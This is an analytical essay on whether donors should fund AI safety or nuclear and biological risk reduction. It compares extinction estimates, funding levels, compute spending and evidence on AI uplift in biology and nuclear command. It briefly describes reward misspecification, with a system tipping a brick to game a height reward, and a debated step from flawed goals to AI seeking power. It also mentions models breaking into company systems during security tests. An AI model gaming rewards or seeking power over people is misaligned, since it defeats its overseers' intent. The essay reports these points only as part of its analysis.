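Vasco Grilo, who also writes on the EA Forum, reached the opposite conclusion from Todd's appeal in early 2024. He compared only the chances of human extinction, a narrower question than Todd's. He worked as a contractor for ALLFED, the food resilience charity, so he was arguing against the interests of a group that paid him.

He put the chance that nuclear war causes extinction in any given year before 2050 at about 6 in a trillion. To get there, he first multiplied three numbers:

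- a 1.3 per cent chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, from forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus;
- a 4.2 per cent chance that such a war blocks enough sunlight with smoke to leave the world short of calories, even if countries shared food equally;
- a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage kills everyone.

The product is about 6 in 10 billion. He then took the geometric mean of this and a much lower figure that he derived from deaths in past wars.

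For AI, he started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year. He raised this to one in 100,000 on his own judgement, which made AI 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. He also counted about $4 billion a year in spending on nuclear risk, most of it by governments, against $114 million on AI safety in 2023, so AI was about 35 times as neglected. Together, these figures gave AI about 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar already spent.

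Spending barely affects this result. If the 35-fold advantage is replaced by the example's $1 billion for AI and $30 million for nuclear work, AI still leads by about 50,000 times. The result depends almost entirely on the nuclear estimate, and the last factor in that estimate is the weakest. Grilo took the one-in-a-million figure from the normal lifespan of mammal species, so he gave a year of worldwide famine the same chance of ending humanity as an ordinary year. He cited a guess of between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 by Luke Oman, who has co-written research on the climate effects of nuclear war. That is ten to a hundred times higher, though it assumes a war that puts nearly twice as much smoke into the upper atmosphere. Even with Oman's guess, AI would remain far ahead on extinction.

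Comparing risks by extinction is also least favorable to nuclear risk, because a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors. Grilo later came to prefer expected deaths per dollar of spending, and said it was unclear whether AI was more pressing than nuclear war on that measure. He had always thought that the best AI grants were much less than 60 million times as good as the best nuclear ones, partly because nuclear work also affects other problems.

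### What a state dollar is worth

In a comment on Todd's post, Grilo objected that Todd was looking at the wrong total. He calculated that losing all private nuclear funding would cut total spending on nuclear risk by only about 1.2 per cent. Todd replied that government spending does count, but that donors can pay for things governments can't, such as lobbying, or policy ideas that people would distrust if they came from one country's government.

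The critic who had called the 80,000 Hours spending figure made up also argued that government and charitable dollars are not interchangeable. In a field with a lot of government money, he said, many of the best uses of charity are to advise, challenge and lobby the government. A larger state budget may make this work more valuable, because there is more money to redirect. Grilo doubted this, reasoning that governments would presumably pay for the projects if they were so good.

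That presumption is fair for research that a defence ministry might want, but weak for criticism of the ministry. At least one past case supports the critic. MacArthur supported work that eventually led to the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Few foundations can point to grants that moved so much public money, which is a reason not to treat the case as typical.

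In the worked example, the two sides differ over whether $3 billion of state spending replaces more or less than $70 million of donors' money. If the only state money that counted were the $31 million budget of the US State Department's arms control bureau, whose work is close to what donors support, the next nuclear dollar would still do about 1.6 times as much good as the next AI dollar. Counting two or three more offices of the same size, in Washington or elsewhere, would put AI ahead. The two sides therefore disagree about which government offices do work that a foundation would otherwise have to fund, and a careful reading of budgets could narrow that disagreement.

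The example also exaggerates the swing between its two rows by using the same weight *w* in both. The weight measures what people would gain by doubling *x*. If *x* is donors' $30 million, doubling it takes another $30 million. If *x* includes governments, doubling it takes another $3 billion, which ought to achieve far more. 80,000 Hours handles this by counting only the money aimed directly at a problem, then lowering the tractability score if most of the useful work happens elsewhere. The relevant question is how much another $30 million from donors would achieve, and either method gives roughly the same answer if applied consistently.

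There are a few direct estimates of how much good extra nuclear funding would do. According to Grilo, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge calculated that doubling the $32 million that donors gave in 2021 would save a life for every $1,550, or about 21,000 lives a year on average. That is about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which looks for promising causes, estimated that lobbying for limits on nuclear arsenals is more than 5,000 times as cost-effective as those charities, but warned that the figure would almost certainly fall on closer study. Grilo cut it to about 50 times. The estimates vary so widely that they have not yet replaced the cruder argument from neglectedness. Comparing them with AI safety would also require knowing how many deaths an AI grant prevents, which depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

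### Where the weights come from

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* estimates both risks, so its figures are easier to compare than estimates by different authors. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for nuclear war. If the two problems are equally tractable, AI gets 100 times the weight, and the next dollar spent on AI is worth three times the next dollar spent on nuclear risk, even when government spending is excluded.

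Ord explained part of his nuclear risk estimate in the comments on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*. He assumed that nuclear war was about ten times as likely to cause civilisation to collapse as to cause extinction directly, and that humanity would recover from a collapse nine times in ten. Direct extinction and a collapse without recovery were then about equally likely, so counting collapse roughly doubled his estimate.

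Arepo replied that recovery could be much harder, because a second industrial civilisation would start with fewer fossil fuels and minerals, and old blueprints would help it only up to our level of technology. It might also have to recover more than once. Ord thought rebuilding would be easier and faster the second time. If the chance of recovery were one in two rather than nine in ten, Ord's nuclear risk would triple to three in a thousand. AI would then have about 33 times the weight of nuclear risk, and in the worked example the two next dollars would be worth the same. Where the next dollar should go could therefore depend on what resources would remain after a collapse, which has nothing to do with AI.

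Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, give a lower figure than Ord for nuclear war. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 of them gave a median chance of 0.074 per cent that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Thirteen nuclear specialists gave 0.55 per cent, about seven times as much.

The tournament's participants hardly agreed on AI risk. Excluding seven people who put the risk at exactly zero, estimates from superforecasters and AI specialists ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, a ratio of nearly 400,000. The dispute over budgets in the worked example concerns a factor of only about 100.

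One can get almost any answer by choosing whose figures to use. Grilo's estimate for AI, one in 100,000 a year, is almost the same as the superforecasters' yearly figure for nuclear war. Pairing the two would give both risks the same weight, and the next dollar would then be about 33 times as valuable for nuclear risk as for AI, counting only donors' money. Combining different people's estimates this way is unsound, because cautious forecasters tend to be cautious about everything. People often do it in conversation, when they compare an AI researcher's fears with a historian's view of the Cold War.

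People who work on AI safety give the highest figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent.

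These figures can't be used directly as a weight for AI. The question covered every cause, and one respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The question also counted permanent disempowerment, which several respondents did not think was necessarily a disaster. There was no separate figure for nuclear war to compare them with.

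Selection bias is a bigger problem. People seldom make a career of preventing a catastrophe they think unlikely, and the organisers invited leaders in the field. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, given them essays promoting those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser accepted the first point for an event about existential risk, but thought many people had probably answered before reading the essays. Selection may also affect nuclear specialists, which could explain part of the gap between their estimates and those of the superforecasters. A fair comparison needs the same group to estimate both risks.

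Thorstad's doubts about AI show how a sceptic can arrive at a far lower weight. He examines a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which starts with powerful AI agents becoming possible and ends with humanity's disempowerment being a catastrophe. The overall probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each judged on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. A sceptic who gives each step half the probability that a believer does will therefore get a total 64 times smaller. This would reduce AI's weight of ten in the worked example to less than one fifth of the nuclear weight.

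Thorstad mainly disputes the step from flawed goals to seeking power over people. He grants that designers often reward the wrong thing. One system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but it learned to tip the red brick on its side because it was rewarded for the height of the brick's top. However, he says that the usual examples come from very simple systems and that language models understand instructions better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a system's answer to a question may not match what it does when given a task. His argument is still a reasonable challenge to anyone who relies heavily on those simple examples.

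### Thresholds, young fields and deadlines

The formula assumes that every dollar brings some benefit. Arepo's essay describes problems where spending yields almost nothing until the last piece is in place, such as developing a vaccine, or making AI safe if any small flaw would be fatal. The easy parts may come first, but someone has to finish the hard parts, so a dollar spent late is worth as much as one spent early, and past spending is no reason to fund a different problem. Similarly, nobody had spent anything on a Covid vaccine in early 2020, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for vaccinating billions of people.

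If AI safety is like this, the next dollar may do more in a field with $1 billion than in one with $30 million, because the larger field is more likely to succeed. But AI safety probably isn't entirely like this. Better monitoring of AI systems can prevent some accidents even if nobody solves the whole problem. Some nuclear work also has thresholds, since a treaty that nobody ratifies may achieve very little.

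The logarithm may also fit young fields poorly. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than his rule predicts at the very beginning of a field and lower near its end. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in scientific fields with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. The last row of the table shows the square root, under which returns decline more slowly. AI safety is a newer field than nuclear policy, so the square root fits it better, and applying one curve to both is a simplification. Cotton-Barratt warns that counting good contributors may be a poor way to measure progress.

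Returns may even rise for a while, if the first grants train the people who make later grants useful. 80,000 Hours thinks this is possible at very small scales, though it isn't sure. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with a factor they call leverage, which measures how existing work affects the value of more work. Leverage allows for returns that stay constant or rise, but a donor would still have to find out which kind of return a field has.

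The timing of advanced AI could matter more than the shape of the curve. Respondents to the summit survey gave median dates of 2030 for a 25 per cent chance, and 2033 for a 50 per cent chance, of AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. If they are right, a safety grant made in 2035 may come too late, while an arms control grant could still be useful then, which is a reason to spend on AI first. Respondents who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing an AI takeover, while the rest leaned clearly towards fewer.

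Expected growth in funding weakens the case for giving the next dollar to AI risk. 80,000 Hours advises donors to consider both the current and future funding for a problem. Grilo expected AI risk to become much less neglected over the following decades and the value of AI grants to fall as a result. Funding for AI safety has since grown so fast that donors have to consider whether a larger funder would support the same work next year anyway. An early grant can still be worth more than a later one if the work takes years or if it trains people whom later grantees will need.

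Nuclear work also has deadlines. Todd was worried about people who were losing their jobs at the time, and if donors wait until the AI question is settled, those people may have retired or found other work. One of his readers was less worried and preferred new people to veterans because the field seemed stuck. But if the veterans are hard to replace, a dollar now could save more than one would estimate from the yearly figure of $30 million.

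## The reply that AI safety spending is still tiny

People who defend the growth in AI safety funding compare the field's $1.8 billion with what companies spend on making AI more capable, and conclude that the field has almost nothing. But a donor who compares the same sum with the $30 million for nuclear work may think AI safety has plenty of money.

### The case for more money

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, makes this case in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies at least $450 million for AI safety that year. Coefficient's own AI commitments came to $168 million, so it probably used a broad definition of AI safety. If climate giving has stayed level, it is only five to eight times the $1.8 billion expected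 for AI safety in 2026.

Coefficient Giving also told potential donors that it could usually offer them AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal ones funded by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Good Ventures turns down some promising projects, including some from conservative policy groups. Many groups want most of their money to come from other donors, so a dollar from a new donor can let Good Ventures give another. Independent funders may also spot opportunities that Coefficient misses. For example, it was slow to expand its grants for technical research.

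These are good reasons to want more funders, but they don't depend on the field being small. The comparison also uses Good Ventures' own AI grants as its baseline, so it can't show whether a nuclear donor should switch to AI.

In the best-known comparison with consumer spending, Toby Ord said at a seminar hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative that humanity spends less on "securing our long-term potential" than on ice cream. He was talking about existential risks in general. In *The Precipice* he wrote that the body that oversees the ban on biological weapons has a smaller budget than the average McDonald's restaurant. Comparisons like these show that societies could afford to spend more on every catastrophic risk, but not which risk should get the money.

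In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The same year, OpenAI pledged to use, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

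A fixed amount of computing power soon becomes a small share of a fast-growing company's total. If that total doubled every six months, a fifth of the original stock would be 1.25 per cent of it two years later.

### The ratio in 2026

Capital spending at the largest technology companies now goes mainly on data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending that four companies forecast in October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in the January forecasts. That is about 400 times the $1.8 billion that donors are expected to give to AI safety.

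The ratio is rough and could be too high or too low. Some of the $730 billion pays for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and much of the rest serves customers. But the figure leaves out researchers' salaries and other companies' data centres. The $1.8 billion leaves out government spending and the companies' own safety research.

Counting company research could change the ratio greatly. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, Anthropic reported that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of 2026. One week at one company with a reputation for caution can't represent the industry. But if a tenth of the $730 billion went to research on advanced AI, and safety got 5 per cent of that tenth, companies would be spending about $3.7 billion on safety, twice as much as donors. The ratio of other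 AI research to all safety spending would then be about 13 to 1.

The 400-to-1 ratio therefore fairly summarizes how little donors give compared with what the industry invests, but it is a poor measure of how much effort goes into safety.

The ratio has also been shrinking. The same four companies' capital spending was about 1,500 times Coefficient's AI safety commitments in 2024 and will be about 730 times in 2026. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their capital spending has almost tripled in two years, while Coefficient's commitments rose about sixfold.

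### The same ratio for nuclear weapons

If a large ratio gave a risk a strong claim on donors, nuclear war would have a stronger claim than AI. According to *Premeditated* (2026), by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before. The United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight together. ICAN wants governments to stop this spending, and parts of its total are estimates. For example, China publishes no reliable figure, so ICAN assumes that 4 per cent of China's military spending goes on nuclear weapons.

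| Risk and money counted | Spending on the source of danger | Spending to reduce the danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, donors only | $720–740 billion (2026) | $1.8 billion (2026) | about 400 to 1 |
| Nuclear war, donors only, Todd's estimate | $119 billion (2025) | $30 million (2024) | about 4,000 to 1 |
| Nuclear war, donors only, highest estimate | $119 billion (2025) | $190 million (2021) | about 625 to 1 |
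| Nuclear war, governments and donors | $119 billion (2025) | $1–10 billion (early 2020s) | 12 to 1, up to 119 to 1 |

Counting only donors' money, the gap is wider for nuclear war than for AI, even on the highest estimate of private giving. To give each risk the same ratio, donors would have to raise nuclear giving about tenfold, to $300 million, before increasing AI safety funding. Including government money for nuclear risk reverses the order, but no comparable total exists for AI.

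Biological risk is harder to treat this way, because no country openly funds biological weapons. Spending on biotechnology would be a poor substitute, since most of it goes to research that endangers nobody.

These ratios can't rank the risks, because a dollar spent on the source of a danger doesn't add a fixed amount of risk. Replacing an old missile with a new one is expensive and may leave the chance of war unchanged, and some of the $119 billion pays for guards and controls that make an accident less likely. A data centre that stores photographs adds nothing to the risk of losing control over AI.

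### If the risk grows with the spending

A better version of the reply is that capability spending makes AI more dangerous, so safety spending has to rise with it. Under the neglectedness formula, *w* / *x*, if the weight of AI risk (*w*) doubles and safety spending (*x*) stays the same, the next safety dollar is worth twice as much. Donors would then have to double safety spending to return the next dollar to its earlier value.

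This version of the argument supports funding work on AI risk much more than work on nuclear war. Nuclear states mostly pay to maintain or replace weapons that have existed for decades, whereas AI companies are paying for abilities that no system has had before. But the argument also helps the critics, because even if the weight of AI risk tripled along with capital spending between 2024 and 2026, Coefficient's funding for AI safety grew sixfold, twice what was needed to keep pace. Judging by that one large funder, AI safety became less neglected even after allowing for the growth in risk.

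The weight may also have risen more slowly than the spending. In Gan's model of a leading AI company, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the computing power it uses, so doubling that power makes progress about 40 per cent faster. Some of the danger depends only on how capable the systems become. More spending brings that danger sooner, leaving safety researchers less time to prepare. Gan assumed the square root rather than estimating it from data, but a less than proportional effect is plausible.

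Slowing the companies down would also narrow the gap. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They did not ask for more safety spending, but slower progress would give existing safety research more time to produce results.

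### Reusing safety work

Safety spending may not have to grow in proportion to capability spending, because researchers can reuse what they learn. A method for detecting deception in one model may work on the next, and many companies can use the same test for hacking skill. But companies have to test each new model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and monitor how people use it, and monitoring costs rise with the number of users.

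In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces every later danger, and in the main version this knowledge never goes out of date. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company also learns from watching the systems it has released. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

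Knowledge gained early also protects against more of the danger still to come, so Gan finds that a company taking computing power from its customers for safety should take more of it at the start. Safety's computing power would start well above its present level, then fall relative to what customers get instead of staying at a fixed ratio. Over the whole period, a plan of this kind cuts the chance of catastrophe in his model from 75 to 51 per cent, while customers lose about an eighth of the services they would have had. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present it as an estimate.

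In Gan's model, learning depends on safety's share of computing power and not on the amount, so the model can't show whether safety work has to keep pace with the industry. If a company froze its safety computing while its total computing grew eightfold in 18 months, safety's share would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Learning would then slow by about a third if the formula holds at so small a share, but it would not slow if learning depended on the amount.

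Safety spending probably needs to rise somewhat as AI companies grow, but not in proportion. Experiments on the newest models cost more as the models get bigger, so a fixed budget would buy fewer of them. But a theoretical result or a monitoring technique doesn't lose value because a company has built another data centre. The work of testing and monitoring each model is harder to reuse, which is a reason for companies to spend more as they grow. It is a weaker reason for donors to spend more, since companies can pay for checks on their own products.

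### How much would be enough

Whether AI safety spending is "tiny" depends on the standard. Bengio and Hinton's standard was a third of research budgets, and Anthropic reported 6 per cent, less than a fifth of that. Donors could not make up the difference, because a third of the four companies' capital spending would be about $243 billion, or 135 times what donors are expected to give AI safety in 2026.

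Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That would be about 215 times what donors give to AI safety, even if they tripled their funding again, to $5.4 billion.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending would be worth its cost. His baseline assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI causes extinction within ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Valuing an American life at $10 million, as government agencies do, he concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk. Across ten million simulations with different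 assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), used Jones's result to argue that AI safety needed more than a thousand times its funding. One per cent of American national income is roughly $290 billion, about 160 times the $1.8 billion expected from donors in 2026.

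The baseline in Jones's March 2025 draft looks too high by his own figures, however. National income is about $85,000 a person, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, a quarter of the cost. The likely cause is that the model measures the value of a life in years of income but spending in ten-year periods, which makes the benefits look ten times larger than they are. The recommended percentages are therefore unreliable as a target for AI safety spending.

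A simpler calculation still supports spending more than $1.8 billion. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Another $10 billion a year would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 340,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, but if the risk is anywhere near 1 per cent, AI safety work would have to be close to useless for $10 billion to achieve less than that.

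Nuclear work passes the same test. Another $30 million a year, which would double private giving by Todd's estimate, would pay for itself if it lowered by one in 11 million the chance of a war that killed a tenth of Americans. Shulman and Thornley argue in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, even without counting the lives of future generations. By this standard, work on all three is underfunded, but a donor still has to choose which to fund with each dollar.

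For that donor, the reply fails if the next AI dollar does less good than the next nuclear dollar, which can happen while AI safety spending is still tiny beside the industry. One reason is that money can arrive faster than anyone can spend it well. In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient's AI staff wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter objected that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The staff member answered that some groups could spend more but would do too little good with it, and that others were waiting for a review or needed money from someone other than Coefficient.

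The ratio is more useful for deciding who should pay for safety research. If the complaint is that companies spend too much on capability compared with safety, they are the obvious source of money. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford business school article on Jones's work, describes the task as diverting money from the AI race to safety research, and Jones raises the possibility of funding this with a tax on AI chips. A 1 per cent levy on the four companies' capital spending would raise about $7.3 billion a year, four times what donors are expected to give AI safety in 2026. It would take no grants from nuclear or pandemic groups, though it might draw away some of their staff.

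## The argument that AI multiplies nuclear and biological risk

The argument is that AI is a risk multiplier, meaning that it makes other dangers more likely or worse. If AI makes a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely, money that makes AI safer also protects people from those dangers. Spending on AI would then compete with spending on those risks less than it seems to, and donors who worry about them may not have to choose.

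Spending on AI safety competes with spending on nuclear and biological risk unless it reduces some of the nuclear and biological risk that AI adds. Even then, a donor would prefer AI safety only if it did so more cheaply than masks, disease surveillance or arms control could.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report written with the Future of Life Institute, uses a formula from national security planning in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers who might do harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the damage. The two organisations think AI may raise all three. Because the factors multiply, the risk would roughly triple if AI raised each by 44 per cent. Cutting any one factor by a third would cut the whole risk by a third, so measures other than AI safety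 can also reduce it. For example, a company that stops its model from explaining how to make a virus lowers the threat, and a stockpile of masks lowers the consequence.

### The biological path

Grey and Segerie (2025), of the French Center for AI Safety, warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that by removing bottlenecks, AI might let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

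AI companies have begun to treat this as a real possibility. In July 2025 OpenAI released the first model that it rated "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous abilities (Exame, *OpenAI anuncia programa de biodefesa para organizações que utilizem sua IA*, 2026). A model rated High could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. In 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

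Both companies are judging their own products, and each has conflicting incentives, since a high rating brings costly safeguards but also advertises a powerful model. The ratings also rest mostly on written tests and expert judgement. Finding out whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work requires observing them in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five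 tasks that together imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received no protocols and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant.

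The AI group did somewhat better on the intermediate tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. The models were good at step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

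A null result from so few successes is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 times as likely, or about a quarter less likely, to 2.62 times as likely.

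The trial could overstate or understate the danger. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so members of the public would have got less help than the participants. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would first have to obtain. But the models are now more than a year old, and no published trial has repeated the experiment with newer ones. The trial also didn't include trained people, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. A trained biologist with bad intentions may be a more likely source of an engineered pandemic than a student with no laboratory experience.

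SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models and also builds systems for detecting outbreaks, reports that leading models now score higher than every human expert it has tested in the expert's own field. Test scores were already impressive in mid-2025, when the models gave beginners little help in the lab, so higher scores don't show how much more the models help now. Researchers have documented very good test results and a modest benefit for novices, but whether AI has raised the chance of an engineered pandemic, and by how much, is still conjecture.

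### The nuclear path

In February 2026 more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and charities met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the meeting. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, paid for the meeting, but the participants wanted to judge each use of AI separately and did not conclude that AI makes the nuclear world either more dangerous or safer.

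Automation and AI have been part of nuclear systems for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). In a background paper for the Washington meeting, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described Perimetr, a Soviet system that could enable a launch without further action by the leadership, once someone had switched it on and certain conditions held. American early warning already relies on software to process infrared and radar signals.

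An AI early-warning system could mistake something harmless for an attack. Long thinks this would add only modestly to the danger of false alarms from the present, half-automated system. AI could also help operators recognise a harmless launch by comparing it with records of earlier ones. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* likewise notes that many experts who warn of destabilising effects also see stabilising ones, such as better warning. It is therefore unclear whether using AI for early warning would raise or lower nuclear risk.

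Participants worried more consistently about speed. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. In another background paper, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations did more than the bomb to make the Cuban Missile Crisis dangerous. Faster analysis might leave leaders less time to notice such mistakes. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for faster adoption of AI, but no crisis has yet tested whether that shortens the time for a nuclear decision.

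Leaders who use AI in command systems, which help them make decisions and send orders, must decide how much of its advice to take. Long imagines the binder of options that an American president would consult being replaced in stages, first by the same pages on a tablet, then by a search tool, then by software that recommends a course of action. Each stage seems reasonable but probably adds risk, because nobody understands well how advanced AI affects human judgement.

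Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who has tested AI systems in war games, said that they seem to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that researchers don't know why. Futurism reports her remark and one by Jon Wolfsthal, then at the Federation of American Scientists, who said that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command. War games are very different from real launch decisions, however, which the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 to leave to humans.

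There is solid evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks, but not that it has been used to attack nuclear forces. According to SecureBio, within about a month in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' real systems during security tests. Nuclear command networks are better protected than most company networks, and some have no connection to the internet. But American plans to modernise them include proposals to use commercial systems, which the Federation of American Scientists says raise new questions about reliability. An intruder could cause a crisis without launching anything, because a government that finds one in its warning network cannot easily tell whether the aim is to spy on the network or to blind it before an attack. AI can also find weaknesses in these networks early enough for their owners to repair them, and the federation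 recommends using it that way.

Two other routes to war are more speculative. If AI could locate submarines and mobile missiles that are now hard to find, a country might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and feel pressure to use them first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a government might also start a war to stop a rival from building AI as capable as the best humans at every mental task, if it believed that such AI would let the rival dominate everyone else. This could happen even if no weapon system used AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think that a race to build such AI has begun.

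Nobody has put a credible number on how much AI changes the chance of nuclear war. AI could even lower it by improving warning systems and equipment checks. A donor who counts AI safety spending as nuclear spending is therefore relying on an unmeasured multiplier that could be less than one.

### The multiplier helps both sides

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has raised the chance of an engineered pandemic over some period from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, and that defences such as masks, clean indoor air and early detection remove a third of whatever risk there is. Those defences would now remove a full percentage point of risk, up from about 0.33 points before AI, so AI would have tripled their value.

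Safeguards on AI models also have something to offer. Suppose they would undo half of the two points that AI added, at the same cost as the defences:

| Situation | Chance without defences | Chance with defences | Points the defences remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1% | 0.67% | 0.33 |
| With AI, no safeguards | 3% | 2% | 1 |
| With AI and safeguards | 2% | 1.33% | 0.67 |

Buying either safeguards or defences alone removes one point of risk. Buying both removes 1.67 points rather than two, because each leaves less risk for the other to reduce. The two kinds of spending therefore compete, and which is the better buy depends on their prices. Safeguards can remove only the risk that AI added, whereas defences work against the whole risk and against natural outbreaks.

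The example assumes that defences work as well against new threats as against old ones. A stockpile of vaccines for known diseases would do less against a virus designed to evade those vaccines. If AI cut the share of risk that defences remove from a third to a ninth, the defences would again remove 0.33 points, and the gain would disappear. Defences that work against any germ are less affected.

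Under the neglectedness formula, if a risk triples, spending on it should triple too. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose fivefold between 2024 and 2026, more than the increase in the example. Nuclear work has had no such increase. If AI raised the chance of nuclear war by a quarter, donors would need to add about $7.5 million a year to the $30 million that Todd estimates. That addition is more than the new nuclear consortium gave in its first round.

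Denkenberger made the same argument for food resilience when his charity, ALLFED, lost much of its funding to AI safety. He wrote that AI could increase the danger of nuclear war, make it easier to engineer a pandemic, and enable cyberattacks that cut off electricity and industry. Any of these could stop food from reaching people, so he thought food resilience could still be a competitive use of additional money even if very powerful AI arrives soon.

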